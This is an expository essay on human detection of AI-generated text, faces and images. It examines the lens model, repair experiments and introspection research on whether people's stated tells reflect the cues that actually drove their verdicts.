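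Like informality, coherence can suggest either human or AI writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had 15 language models judge 16,000 texts and explain their verdicts. The models associated structured, generic writing with AI. Specific details sometimes led them to accept AI text as human, and they cited coherence for both verdicts. An overall score for coherence would mean little, because it would depend on how often the models used it for each verdict.

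### Reasons in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a person chats by text and tries to tell a human from a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 402 people each chatted for up to five minutes with either a human or one of three AI systems, then gave a verdict, their confidence and a reason. In 43% of cases the reason concerned linguistic style, such as spelling or tone.

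An informal tone was among the top reasons people gave for answering "human", and an overly informal tone was among the top reasons for answering "AI". Suspicion was reasonable because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to use slang and make spelling mistakes. Excluding conversations with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about 74% of "AI" verdicts were right but only about 40% of "human" verdicts were, mainly because two-thirds of the remaining conversations were with an AI. Informality could therefore seem a good or a bad cue depending on which verdict people used it to support.

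The coding adds more uncertainty. When two coders tagged the same 100 conversations, on average only 49% of one coder's reason tags matched the other's. That figure includes agreement by chance.

Jones and Bergen also looked at what participants asked and found that those who accused their partner of being an AI were right 80% of the time. They point out that people may make the accusation because they have already recognised the AI. A written reason can also come after the verdict, since a person who is already sure can often find something to say about the conversation.

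The later experiment by Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, avoids the problem of verdict markers. Each participant chatted with a human and an AI at the same time and then chose which one was human. Every verdict has the same form and every pair contains one human and one AI, so no phrase can score well just by going with "AI" or "human" verdicts. The 1,023 rounds offer a cleaner comparison between reasons than studies that show one item at a time.

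Linguistic style was again the most common kind of reason (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many participants gave only a gut feeling. Participants judged most accurately when they cited how their partner handled questions or their partner's lack of knowledge. One participant reasoned that their partner "didn't know something that any AI should know".

But the opponents varied in difficulty. Participants picked the real human 77% of the time against ELIZA and only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 instructed to act like a particular kind of young person. One reason about how a partner handled questions was "always asks question back", which is typical of ELIZA. If such reasons came mostly from rounds with ELIZA, they would have high accuracy because the opponent was easy. The researchers could test this by comparing reasons within the rounds against each AI, and they have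 published the transcripts.

### Informative but not used

A cue that goes with correct answers may not have affected any of them, even when the comparison is limited to one judge giving the same verdict on equally difficult items. For example, a hypothetical viewer judges portraits only by the skin, and calls 700 of 1,000 AI portraits and 400 of 1,000 real ones "AI". After each "AI" verdict, the viewer looks for a reason to write down and mentions the earrings if they don't match. The earrings differ in 12% of the AI portraits and 3% of the real ones, whatever the skin looks like.

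The viewer will mention earrings for 84 AI portraits and 12 real ones. "AI" verdicts will be right 87.5% of the time when the viewer mentions earrings and 61.4% of the time otherwise. This 26-point difference is about as large as the one for skin texture in the portrait study, but the earrings didn't change any verdicts, because the viewer noticed them only after deciding. Mentions of earrings go with correct answers because earrings help distinguish AI portraits from real ones.

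People may also rely on a cue that is a poor guide to the truth, as creases would be if people really did reject receipts because of them. The lens model, a framework from the psychology of judgement, therefore measures how well a cue predicts the truth separately from how strongly it predicts people's verdicts.

Russell and colleagues came closer to testing whether experts use the signs they name. They collected the signs their experts looked for and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them. Mentions of vocabulary in correct explanations fell from 57.1% to 42.3%, but the majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that set. The experts may not have needed the signs they had listed, or they may have used the ones that were left, since the instructions failed to remove them all.

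## How can researchers test whether a stated tell was used?

Verdicts are evidence of which cues people used. If a viewer judges hundreds of portraits and answers "AI" more often when the skin is smoother, smoothness, or something correlated with it, affects those verdicts, whatever reasons the viewer writes. Researchers can look for such patterns in verdicts they already have. They can also change a cue and see whether the verdicts change.

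### Two sets of weights

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is a way of looking for patterns. Researchers first measure the cues in every item, for example by having a separate group of people rate each portrait for smoothness and symmetry. Then they fit two regressions, one for the truth and one for the verdicts:

log-odds that the portrait is AI = a₀ + a₁ × smoothness + a₂ × symmetry

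log-odds that a viewer answers "AI" = b₀ + b₁ × smoothness + b₂ × symmetry

The *a* weights describe how diagnostic each cue is when the other stays the same. The *b* weights describe how strongly each cue predicts the verdict. If b₁ is large and a₁ is zero, verdicts follow smoothness even though it doesn't help identify AI-generated content. If many viewers write "too smooth" but b₁ is close to zero, their verdicts provide no evidence that they relied on smoothness. Researchers usually report a weight as an odds ratio, e^b. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance of an "AI" answer from 50% to 60%, and an odds ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged.

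These weights are still correlations. Smooth faces may tend to be symmetrical, and the more closely two cues go together, the harder it is to tell from a regression which one matters. If smooth faces also tend to have blurred backgrounds and nobody measured the backgrounds, the weight for smoothness will include any effect of the blur.

Pooling viewers can also hide a cue that all of them used. If half of them take spelling mistakes as a sign of AI and the other half take them as a sign of a human, the pooled weight for spelling mistakes will be about zero. Fitting a separate regression for each viewer would solve this, but it requires far more verdicts per person than most studies collect.

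### Family, pronouns and grammar in online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, compared people's reasons, their verdicts and the truth. They took profiles from Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers, and trained language models to write similar ones. In the three main experiments, 4,000 people judged 12 or 16 profiles each and were right only 50 to 52% of the time. But they agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, so some of their mistakes had a common source.

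Low accuracy could mean that there were few reliable cues to find, or that people relied on the wrong ones. Both explanations come from research on lie detection, where Hartwig and Bond (2011) had already applied the lens model to people's judgements in a meta-analysis, *Why do lie-catchers fail?*

Halfway through the task, each participant explained one judgement. Two researchers coded a sample of 800 explanations, recording whether the participant took the feature they mentioned as a sign of AI or of a human. About 40% of the explanations concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone.

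The researchers then measured about 180 features of the texts. Software counted most of them. For three others, 1,300 new people marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A selection procedure cut the list to 15 features, which went into one regression for the verdicts and one for the truth. Odds ratios above 1 point towards AI:

| Feature | Share of explanations that mention it | Odds ratio for suspecting AI | Odds ratio for being AI |
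|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 7%, as a sign of AI | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 2%, as a sign of AI | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical errors | 7% as a sign of AI, 5% as a sign of a human | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| First-person pronouns | 4%, as a sign of a human | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Family | 6%, as a sign of a human | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Contractions | no separate code | 0.95 | 1.13 |
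| Long words | no separate code | 1.03 | 0.78 |

People's reasons fit their verdicts for mentions of family and first-person pronouns. Some people said these suggested a human author, and profiles containing them attracted less suspicion, although they were no more likely to be human. Repetition was the best sign of AI in the table and was also associated with suspicion, but hardly anyone mentioned it. Contractions and long words were associated with verdicts in the wrong direction, and the coders had no category for either.

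In their explanations, people cited grammatical errors as a sign of human writing almost as often as a sign of AI writing. These opposite habits may cancel out, so the odds ratio of 1.05 could hide people who relied heavily on errors. Researchers can't check this person by person, because each person gave only 12 or 16 verdicts, too few to fit 15 weights.

The reasons also match the verdicts partly because Jakesch and colleagues designed some of their measures after reading what participants wrote. All the effects are small. An odds ratio of 0.91 lowers a 50% chance of suspicion to about 48%. Together, the 15 features predicted 57.6% of new verdicts correctly, compared with about 54% for always guessing "human", so other factors or noise decided most of these verdicts.

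In three further experiments, the researchers generated many new profiles and used models trained on the earlier verdicts to pick those that people would probably take for human. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles that people had really written. This is strong evidence that the verdicts depend on the text in a predictable way.

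The freelancing experiment is weaker evidence about any single cue, because the researchers selected whole texts instead of editing them. One ordinary AI profile lists degrees and experience with servers, while one of the selected profiles introduces a grandmother in Iowa who loves to tell stories. The two differ in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in the mention of family. To test the family cue alone, researchers would have to add a sentence about grandchildren to the server engineer's profile and leave the rest unchanged.

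### Cues that people read backwards

A cue can distinguish AI-generated content from real content and affect people's verdicts, yet still make them less accurate. Miller, Steward and colleagues (*AI Hyperrealism*, 2023) showed 124 White US adults portraits of White people, half real and half made by StyleGAN2. Participants called 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real faces human, then described what information they had used.

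The researchers drew up 14 attributes from these answers and from theories of face perception. Another 610 people each rated faces on one attribute. The researchers didn't tell them that any of the faces were artificial, and excluded the 44 who guessed. This is a good precaution, because a viewer who suspects that a face is artificial may rate its eyes as lifeless for that reason.

The ratings explained 62% of the variation in how often people judged a face to be human. Faces seemed more human if they were well-proportioned, familiar-looking or had lively eyes, and less human if they were memorable, symmetrical, attractive or smooth-skinned. When the researchers added whether each face was real to the model, they found that three attributes misled people. The AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and viewers took these qualities as signs of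 a real person. Attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting helped viewers judge correctly. Smooth skin strongly predicted "AI" verdicts but had no significant effect on accuracy, because the AI faces were hardly smoother than the real ones.

A participant who wrote "I looked at whether the features were in proportion" could have been describing a cue that was present, diagnostic and used, but that led to the wrong answer. The 14 ratings alone held enough information for a program to classify 94% of the faces correctly.

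The model has the weaknesses of any regression. Ratings of how expressive and how genuinely happy a face looked got weights of similar size in opposite directions, and neither was statistically reliable. This often happens when two measures overlap. Cues that nobody measured must also matter. Slightly more than half of the tendency to see AI faces as human (0.22 of 0.41) remained after accounting for the measured attributes, although Miller and colleagues write that these attributes explained most of it.

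They also analysed the data by face, pooling all the viewers. This shows that symmetry was associated with "AI" verdicts overall, but not whether that held for the people who said they had looked at symmetry. The data are public, and each participant judged 100 faces, which is enough to estimate how much a few features influenced each person's verdicts. If symmetry had more influence among those who mentioned it, the written answers would be some evidence of which features people used.

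### Newer faces

In two 2026 studies that used other generators, participants did not call AI faces real more often than they called real faces real. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 real faces and 20 made with Adobe Firefly, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants called about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces real.

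Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how much they had used each of eight attributes from the earlier study. Image quality had the highest average rating, 4.4, followed by smooth skin at 4.1. Only the ratings for smooth skin were reliably related to the verdicts. People who reported using it more answered "real" less often and were more accurate.

This is weaker evidence than a lens model would give, because the analysis did not include how smooth each face was. Like the end-of-session checklists, it can't distinguish people who used a cue from people who were more suspicious or more capable judges overall. The analysis also involved 16 tests, one for each combination of eight attributes and two outcomes, and about one in 20 such tests is significant by chance.

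People may have been right about using the other seven attributes, despite the lack of a link. Someone who relies on proportions might answer "real" to well-proportioned faces and "AI" to the rest, and still give as many "real" answers as everyone else. To detect this, Ivory and colleagues would need to test whether verdicts followed proportions more closely among people who claimed to use proportions.

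In the other study, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people classified grey, closely cropped faces without hair or accessories. They were right about 65% of the time. When asked about their strategy, 67% mentioned texture or other surface cues, 44% intuition and 37% particular features such as the eyes.

Sulimani and colleagues suggest that their participants did better than those in the 2023 study because they relied on different cues. The participants' stated reasons alone can't support this explanation, since the faces also came from a different generator and participants had already seen each face twice in a memory task.

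The study did measure one cue, attractiveness. Participants had rated the AI faces as much more attractive than the real ones, and the researchers tested whether attractiveness predicted how accurately people classified a face. It didn't, but accuracy is the wrong outcome for testing whether people used the cue. If people took attractive faces for AI, they would do better on attractive AI faces and worse on attractive real ones, and the two effects could cancel out. The outcome should instead be the verdict, as in the second equation of the lens model.

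### When stated and predictive cues only partly match

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same comparison, depending on where they start. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025), 27 people without medical training read descriptions of a picture and judged whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia. Like detecting AI-generated text, this task involves a verdict, a true answer and cues in a text. A language model checked each of the 514 descriptions for 38 features, such as short sentences. At the end, 18 of the 27 judges described patterns they had noticed.

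Four features predicted the majority verdict: vague language, short sentences, and whether the speaker mentioned the girl or the mother in the picture. Each appeared in at least one judge's report. But the judges most often named repeated ideas (10 people), disfluencies such as false starts (7) and improbable interpretations (5), and none of these predicted the verdicts. The reports therefore look accurate if researchers check whether judges named the predictive features, but poor if they check whether the features judges named most often were predictive. The paper includes both conclusions, and its discussion raises the possibility that people do not rely on the features they think they do.

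That may be true, but the regression fits the human verdicts too poorly to establish it. On the measure of fit that Peled-Cohen and colleagues use, the regression for human verdicts scored 0.058, compared with 0.209 for the clinical diagnoses and 0.527 for the verdicts of language models. A cue missing from the regression may still have mattered. The procedure also dropped weak predictors one by one, so it could have removed disfluency and kept vague language if the two often occurred together. And the verdict for each text was a majority vote of ten people who often disagreed, including about what a cue meant, so all ten could have used repetition without any effect showing in the vote.

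### Changing what people see

An experiment can avoid the problem of correlated cues by changing only one thing, but many experiments change several at once.

Jiang, Lu and Dale (2025), in *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, paired 136 news photographs with two captions, one by a journalist and one by GPT-4 with vision. In the second of their two experiments, 186 students picked the caption they thought AI had written. One group could read the news article, which GPT-4 had also been given before writing. In the other group, neither the students nor GPT-4 had the article. Students could identify the AI captions without the article, but they were at chance (51%) with it.

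Regressions suggest a reason. AI captions named fewer people than the journalists' captions, and students rightly tended to suspect captions without names. When the AI had the article, it could supply the names. Emotional words were also a sign of AI, but students were slightly less likely to suspect captions that contained them.

Still, the article changed more than the names. It also added places, affected the captions' length and gave the students something to check the captions against. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design may not establish causes, and they plan to vary the context more narrowly. The simplest test would be to replace "a politician" with the politician's name in one AI caption and show each version to different readers.

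Limiting viewing time is an even broader intervention. Before their work with intelligence analysts, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts from 50,444 visitors to a website for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. After the first five images, the site showed each picture for a randomly chosen time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or without a limit. Accuracy on AI images was 72% after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. A one-second look was therefore enough for most of the correct verdicts, and longer viewing added about ten percentage points.

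Extra time helped most with images that contained functional faults, such as a guitar with slack strings. Accuracy on these improved by 18% between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic faults. But a time limit makes every cue harder to examine, and many images had more than one kind of fault, so a viewer who needed ten seconds for the guitar picture may have spent them looking at the player's fingers rather than the strings.

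The same visitors left 34,675 optional comments on why an image looked AI-generated, which GPT-3.5 sorted into themes. The researchers also annotated the faults in 218 of the harder AI images themselves:

| Kind of fault | Share of comments | Share of annotated images |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 61% | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | 30% | 39.0% |
| Functional | 21% | 58.7% |
| Physical, such as wrong shadows | 15% | 9.2% |
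| Social or cultural | 4% | 5.5% |

Functional faults were the most common kind in the images, but people mentioned them only about a third as often as anatomical ones. This fits the finding that functional faults take longer to notice. But the two columns describe different sets of images. The researchers annotated only images that fewer than 80% of people had identified, while the comments could also concern easier ones, where a mangled hand might be obvious. One theme in the comments was "anatomical and functional anomalies", so some comments about hands may also count as functional.

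Kamali and colleagues could connect the two kinds of evidence by comparing comments across viewing times. If people cited the guitar strings as often after one second as after twenty, and others couldn't see the strings clearly in that time, the comments would probably be guesses about what AI gets wrong. If such comments appeared only at longer viewing times, along with the gain in accuracy, there would be much better evidence that people used the strings to make their judgment.

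Covering part of an image comes closer to testing a particular region. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, showed people 25 real videos and 25 in which software had altered a face. Some videos, chosen at random, appeared upside down, some with the face split and misaligned, and some with a black bar over the eyes. Among paid participants, the bar lowered accuracy on the deepfakes by 6.3 percentage points, from about 57%, but made no significant difference on the real videos.

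Something about the eye region must therefore have helped people recognise some of the deepfakes. The bar hid the gaze, the blinking, any glasses and the edges of the altered skin, so we can't tell from this result which of these helped. Covering the eyes also disrupts how people perceive a face as a whole. Groh and colleagues chose their alterations to cause this disruption, so that they could test whether people's specialised ability to process faces helps them detect deepfakes.

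An alteration that removes one reason to answer "AI" can also add a new one. With the videos upside down, the paid participants' accuracy on deepfakes hardly changed, but their accuracy on real videos fell by 9.1 points because real people looked more suspicious that way.

### Repairing the earrings

To test a stated tell directly, researchers would repair only the fault that people name, such as the mismatched earrings in an AI portrait. They should show the original, the repaired portrait, and a third version with an edit of the same size somewhere harmless, such as a patch of hair, because retouching can leave its own traces. Swapping one earring in a real portrait would show whether the mismatch can also make people suspect a real image, as well as keep them suspicious of an AI one.

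Suppose 100 viewers see the original. Seventy answer "AI", and 42 of those name the earrings. Of 100 similar viewers who see the repaired version, 65 answer "AI". These figures are meant as exact percentages. In a real study with 100 viewers per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. Detecting a five-point effect reliably would take roughly 1,400 viewers per group.

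If the repair never turns a "real" answer into an "AI" one, about five of the original 70 verdicts depended on the mismatch. Even if all five came from the 42 people who named the earrings, the other 37 would probably have answered "AI" anyway. A chart that gave 42 as the number of verdicts that depended on the earrings would overstate it by a factor of eight or more.

The assumption may not hold, because a perfectly matched pair might make a few viewers suspicious. If the repair created four new "AI" verdicts, it must also have removed nine to leave 65, and the minimum would drop from 37 to 33.

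Researchers also can't tell from the experiment which viewers the five were. Hardly anyone shown the repaired portrait will mention mismatched earrings, so comparing the people who named them in each group won't help. Researchers could instead use other portraits to find out beforehand who tends to mention earrings, then randomly assign both those people and everyone else to the two versions. If the repair changed a larger share of verdicts among the people who tend to mention earrings, naming a tell would be evidence of using it, at least for that tell.

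### Verdicts with more than one support

The 37 people may have counted the earrings against the portrait. They would have reached the same verdict without them because the skin was waxy too. A verdict is overdetermined when several cues are present and fewer would have been enough. Removing one cue then doesn't change the verdict, however much that cue contributed.

Suppose a viewer answers "AI" once the evidence reaches three points, and the earrings, the skin and a garbled background are worth two points each. Repairing any one of them lowers the total from six to four, so the verdict stays the same. A researcher who tested each repair separately could wrongly conclude that the viewer used none of the cues.

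Researchers can deal with this by repairing cues in combination:

| Version of the portrait | "AI" verdicts per 100 viewers |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Earrings repaired | 65 |
| Skin repaired | 62 |
| Both repaired | 40 |

The separate repairs remove five and eight "AI" verdicts, at most 13 in total, while repairing both removes 30. If repairs never create "AI" verdicts, at least 17 verdicts remained after either repair alone but disappeared when both were made. For those viewers, either the earrings or the skin alone was enough for an "AI" verdict. The first experiment would not have shown this.

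Confidence ratings can also help. If viewers of the repaired portrait still answer "AI" but feel less sure, the earrings probably added to their suspicion but weren't necessary for that answer. In the deepfake experiment, turning the videos upside down lowered the paid participants' confidence by two points.

Even the full set of repairs cannot separate two kinds of people among the 37. Some became suspicious when they noticed the earrings and would have noticed the skin a moment later. Others decided because of the skin and noticed the earrings while looking for something to write. Both groups wrote "earrings" about the original portrait and answer "AI" to the repaired one. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about the order of events, such as what a person looked at or said before deciding.

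### What a coder can record

Suppose a participant answers "AI", clicks on the left ear and writes, "The earrings don't match, and it just looks fake." The coder can record that the participant named the earrings, took them as a sign of AI and also reported a general impression. The coder can then check the portrait and add whether the earrings differ. The coder should also record the location of the click as the ear.

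The coder can't record that the earrings decided the verdict, or infer that they counted for more than the general impression because the participant mentioned them first. "The earrings gave it away" is a stronger claim than a passing mention and can have a separate code in the codebook, but it is still the participant's claim. A label such as "names earrings as a sign of AI" makes this clear, unlike "used earrings".

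If researchers later find in a repair experiment that the mismatch adds five "AI" verdicts per 100 viewers, they should record that figure with the portrait's other properties, such as its generator, and leave the codes for individual responses unchanged.

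## How well can people report what drove a judgement?

Repair experiments need hundreds of viewers and test only one or two cues at a time. Researchers could skip most of them if people could reliably say what had influenced their verdicts. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how well people can do this. Little of their research concerns AI-generated content, but it covers the same situation, in which someone makes a judgement and a researcher then asks what influenced it.

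### Identical stockings and a missing passage

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe how something influenced their judgement. When asked, they infer a plausible influence from theories that most people around them share. This may feel like looking inward, but an outsider could make the same inference.

In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had any effect, virtually all said it had not.

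In another experiment, students made the opposite mistake. The 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read the whole scene, while others read versions without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. Leaving out a passage changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact.

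Removing the crib passage in the second experiment is the same kind of test as repairing the earrings in a portrait. Readers named the passage as an influence, but removing it made no detectable difference. In the stocking experiment, position affected people's choices, but nobody named it as an influence.

Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

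They also describe how people who are asked about an object are likely to think of its own features and miss the influence of the context. In a third experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

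In a labelling study, a slightly odd portrait may look real because the previous one was grotesque, but few participants would write that down. Familiarity may also affect judgements. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) notes that people tend to like things they have seen before without reporting that this influenced them. Sulimani and colleagues' participants had already seen each face twice when they classified it. If this made some faces seem more real, the participants' descriptions of texture and intuition probably wouldn't reveal it.

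### Comparing participants with observers

Nisbett and Wilson accept that reports are often right. If a stranger hits you and you say that this is why you dislike him, you are surely correct. But anyone who heard about the incident would give the same explanation, so your answer doesn't show that you observed your own thinking. They therefore propose counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

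Nisbett and Bellows ran this test with a long application file for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing readers who had seen a fact with readers who had not. Observers who had not seen the file answered general questions, such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked that person.

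The table shows how closely the reports matched the observers' guesses and the real effects, as correlations:

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know which facts should matter when judging intelligence. Readers and observers were about equally wrong about what had influenced the ratings of the other three qualities.

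These correlations are imprecise because each one compares averages for only five facts. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the low figures in the last column are compatible with moderately accurate reports. Averages also can't show whether the readers who said the coffee had put them off were the ones it had put off.

Smith and Miller (1978) argued in an early reply that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. When they reanalysed the data from the job application, they found evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. They thought it more useful to ask when people can report such influences than whether they can.

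Participants and observers can also agree for reasons other than a shared theory. Both may be right, or both may be guessing what the researcher wants to hear. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises the second possibility, and concludes that similarity between participants' and observers' reports is a confounded test of whether people lack access to their own cognitive processes. A result in which participants are clearly more accurate than observers is easier to interpret than one in which the two groups do equally well.

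### Was position the reason?

The shoppers in the stocking experiment may have been right to say that they chose by quality, although the experiment has become a standard example of unconscious influence. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, give an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Suppose the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the current pair if it seemed no worse than the previous one. Because all the pairs were identical, they would end up with the one on the far right. Position would then have affected their choice only by determining the order in which they compared quality.

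Newell and Shanks distinguish between a proximal cause, the information a person acts on when choosing, and a distal cause, which affects the choice only through the proximal one. They give the example of someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

The same distinction applies to images. Suppose heavy compression smooths the skin in a real photograph, and more viewers then call the photograph AI-generated. Viewers who write "skin too smooth" without mentioning compression have still named the proximal cause correctly. An experiment that varied only the compression would show that compression affected verdicts, but it would not show that the viewers were wrong about their reasons.

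Newell and Shanks set four conditions that a report must meet before a researcher can use it to claim that an influence was unconscious. The examples in the last column come from labelling studies:

| Condition | What it requires | How a labelling study can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Pressures that don't affect the judgement, such as a wish to seem sensible, don't affect the report either | Participants expect a quiz on a list of tells |
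| Relevance | The question concerns information on which the person could have based the judgement | Researchers ask about compression, but viewers judged smoothness |
| Immediacy | People report during the judgement, if this doesn't change it, or as soon as possible afterwards | Participants fill in a checklist after 20 portraits |
| Sensitivity | People have good conditions for remembering, such as the same material in front of them | The picture has disappeared when the question arrives |

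The study of online profiles by Jakesch and colleagues illustrates why these conditions matter. Participants were slightly less suspicious of profiles that used contractions, although the coders had no category for contractions. This doesn't establish that contractions influenced people unconsciously, because asking people to explain a single verdict in a few words can miss some of what mattered. Contractions also make a text sound casual, and many participants mentioned tone. They may have been reporting the effect of the contractions without naming the contractions themselves.

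Sher and Winkielman (2014), in a commentary on Newell and Shanks's review, agree that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of what people know about their own judgements. Newell and Shanks go further, concluding that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. They also cite experiments from the 1980s in which participants reported or predicted their own responses better than observers did. One was by White, who had criticised the original methods in 1980.

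### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most detailed account of when reports are trustworthy, and later expanded it into a book. In their account, short-term memory holds the few things a person is currently attending to, and people can say these aloud as they think them. Some are still available a few seconds later, but after that people have to retrieve them from long-term memory, which is slower and less reliable. People can't remember something they never attended to, so if asked about it they have to infer an answer.

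Reports can be very accurate under good conditions. Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated the rule they were following before they placed each card. They followed the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Asking people why they did something is riskier than asking what they were thinking. Most people don't go through their reasons while acting, so they have to come up with them when asked. Asking what would have happened otherwise is riskier still, because they have no such event to remember. Ericsson and Simon point out that many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed compared separate groups, so participants couldn't remember why they behaved differently from people in a condition they never experienced.

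This is a serious problem if we rely on participants to identify a used cue. Participants can remember noticing that the earrings in the portrait didn't match, but they have normally seen only that version, so they can't tell from memory what they would have answered if the earrings had matched.

The following requests run roughly from the most to the least trustworthy on this account:

| Request | When it comes | What the answer can draw on |
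|---|---|---|
| "Say aloud whatever you are thinking" | While the person is judging the portrait | What the person is attending to |
| "What went through your mind?" | Seconds after the verdict | Recent memory |
| "Why did you answer 'AI'?" | Seconds after the verdict | Recent memory, the portrait if it is still visible, and ideas about what AI gets wrong |
| "Which cues did you use?" | After 20 portraits | Patchy memories and general ideas about the task |
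| "What would you have answered if the earrings had matched?" | At any time | A guess |

A reason typed after a verdict usually belongs in the middle. It helps that the reason comes soon after the judgement and concerns one particular item. But it answers a "why" question, and people can fill gaps in their memory by looking at the portrait again. People may also filter their answers when they type. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of creativity in which people gave fewer and different ideas in writing than aloud, apparently because writing led them to evaluate and censor their ideas.

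The wording of the request can affect how strong a typed reason is as evidence. "What gave it away?" assumes that something did. "Write down anything you noticed before you answered" asks for memories instead of causes, and lets people say they noticed nothing. A tick for "earrings" is weaker evidence than an unprompted "the left one is a hoop and the right one is a stud", because a person can tick a box without remembering anything about the portrait.

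### When there is nothing to report

People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they recognised it by. According to Ericsson and Simon, this kind of recognition is so fast that only its result reaches short-term memory. If some viewers recognise an AI portrait in the same way, "it just feels off" may be a complete and accurate report. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website recognised most AI images after a one-second look, which leaves little time to consciously inspect details such as earrings.

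Practice can have the same effect, because steps that people once took deliberately become automatic, and people don't remember taking them. The most experienced judges might therefore give less informative reasons than people who are still learning. This may apply less to the expert readers that Russell and colleagues tested, because reading an article takes time and its suspicious features are often words that a reader can repeat.

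Missing reasons are thus a different problem from false ones. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a record of someone's spoken thoughts relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains". A participant who says while thinking aloud that the earrings differ probably noticed the earrings, but the skin could also have influenced them even if they never mentioned it.

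Researchers can measure how much a written rule leaves out. In an experiment by Wilson that Ericsson and Simon describe, participants learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written, and people new to the task sorted them using the same written rules. The participants' second attempts agreed more closely with the newcomers' sorting than with their own first attempts, so they had originally known more than they wrote. Still, all three sets of results were similar, so the rules captured most of what people had used.

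Even a perfect spoken report can't show which of the faults a participant noticed drove their judgement. If a participant says "the earrings don't match... and the skin's waxy... AI", they noticed both faults before answering, so they didn't find the earrings later while searching for something to write. The repair experiments could not rule that out. But either fault might have been enough for the participant to answer "AI" without the other.

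### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) collected reasons that could not be entirely true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked them to choose the more attractive face. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen instead.

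Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included people who later said they had suspected something. On most of the other swapped trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. One participant said they liked earrings, although the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

The researchers call this choice blindness. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, explanations for swapped and genuine choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swaps and weren't just too polite to mention them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's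 work.

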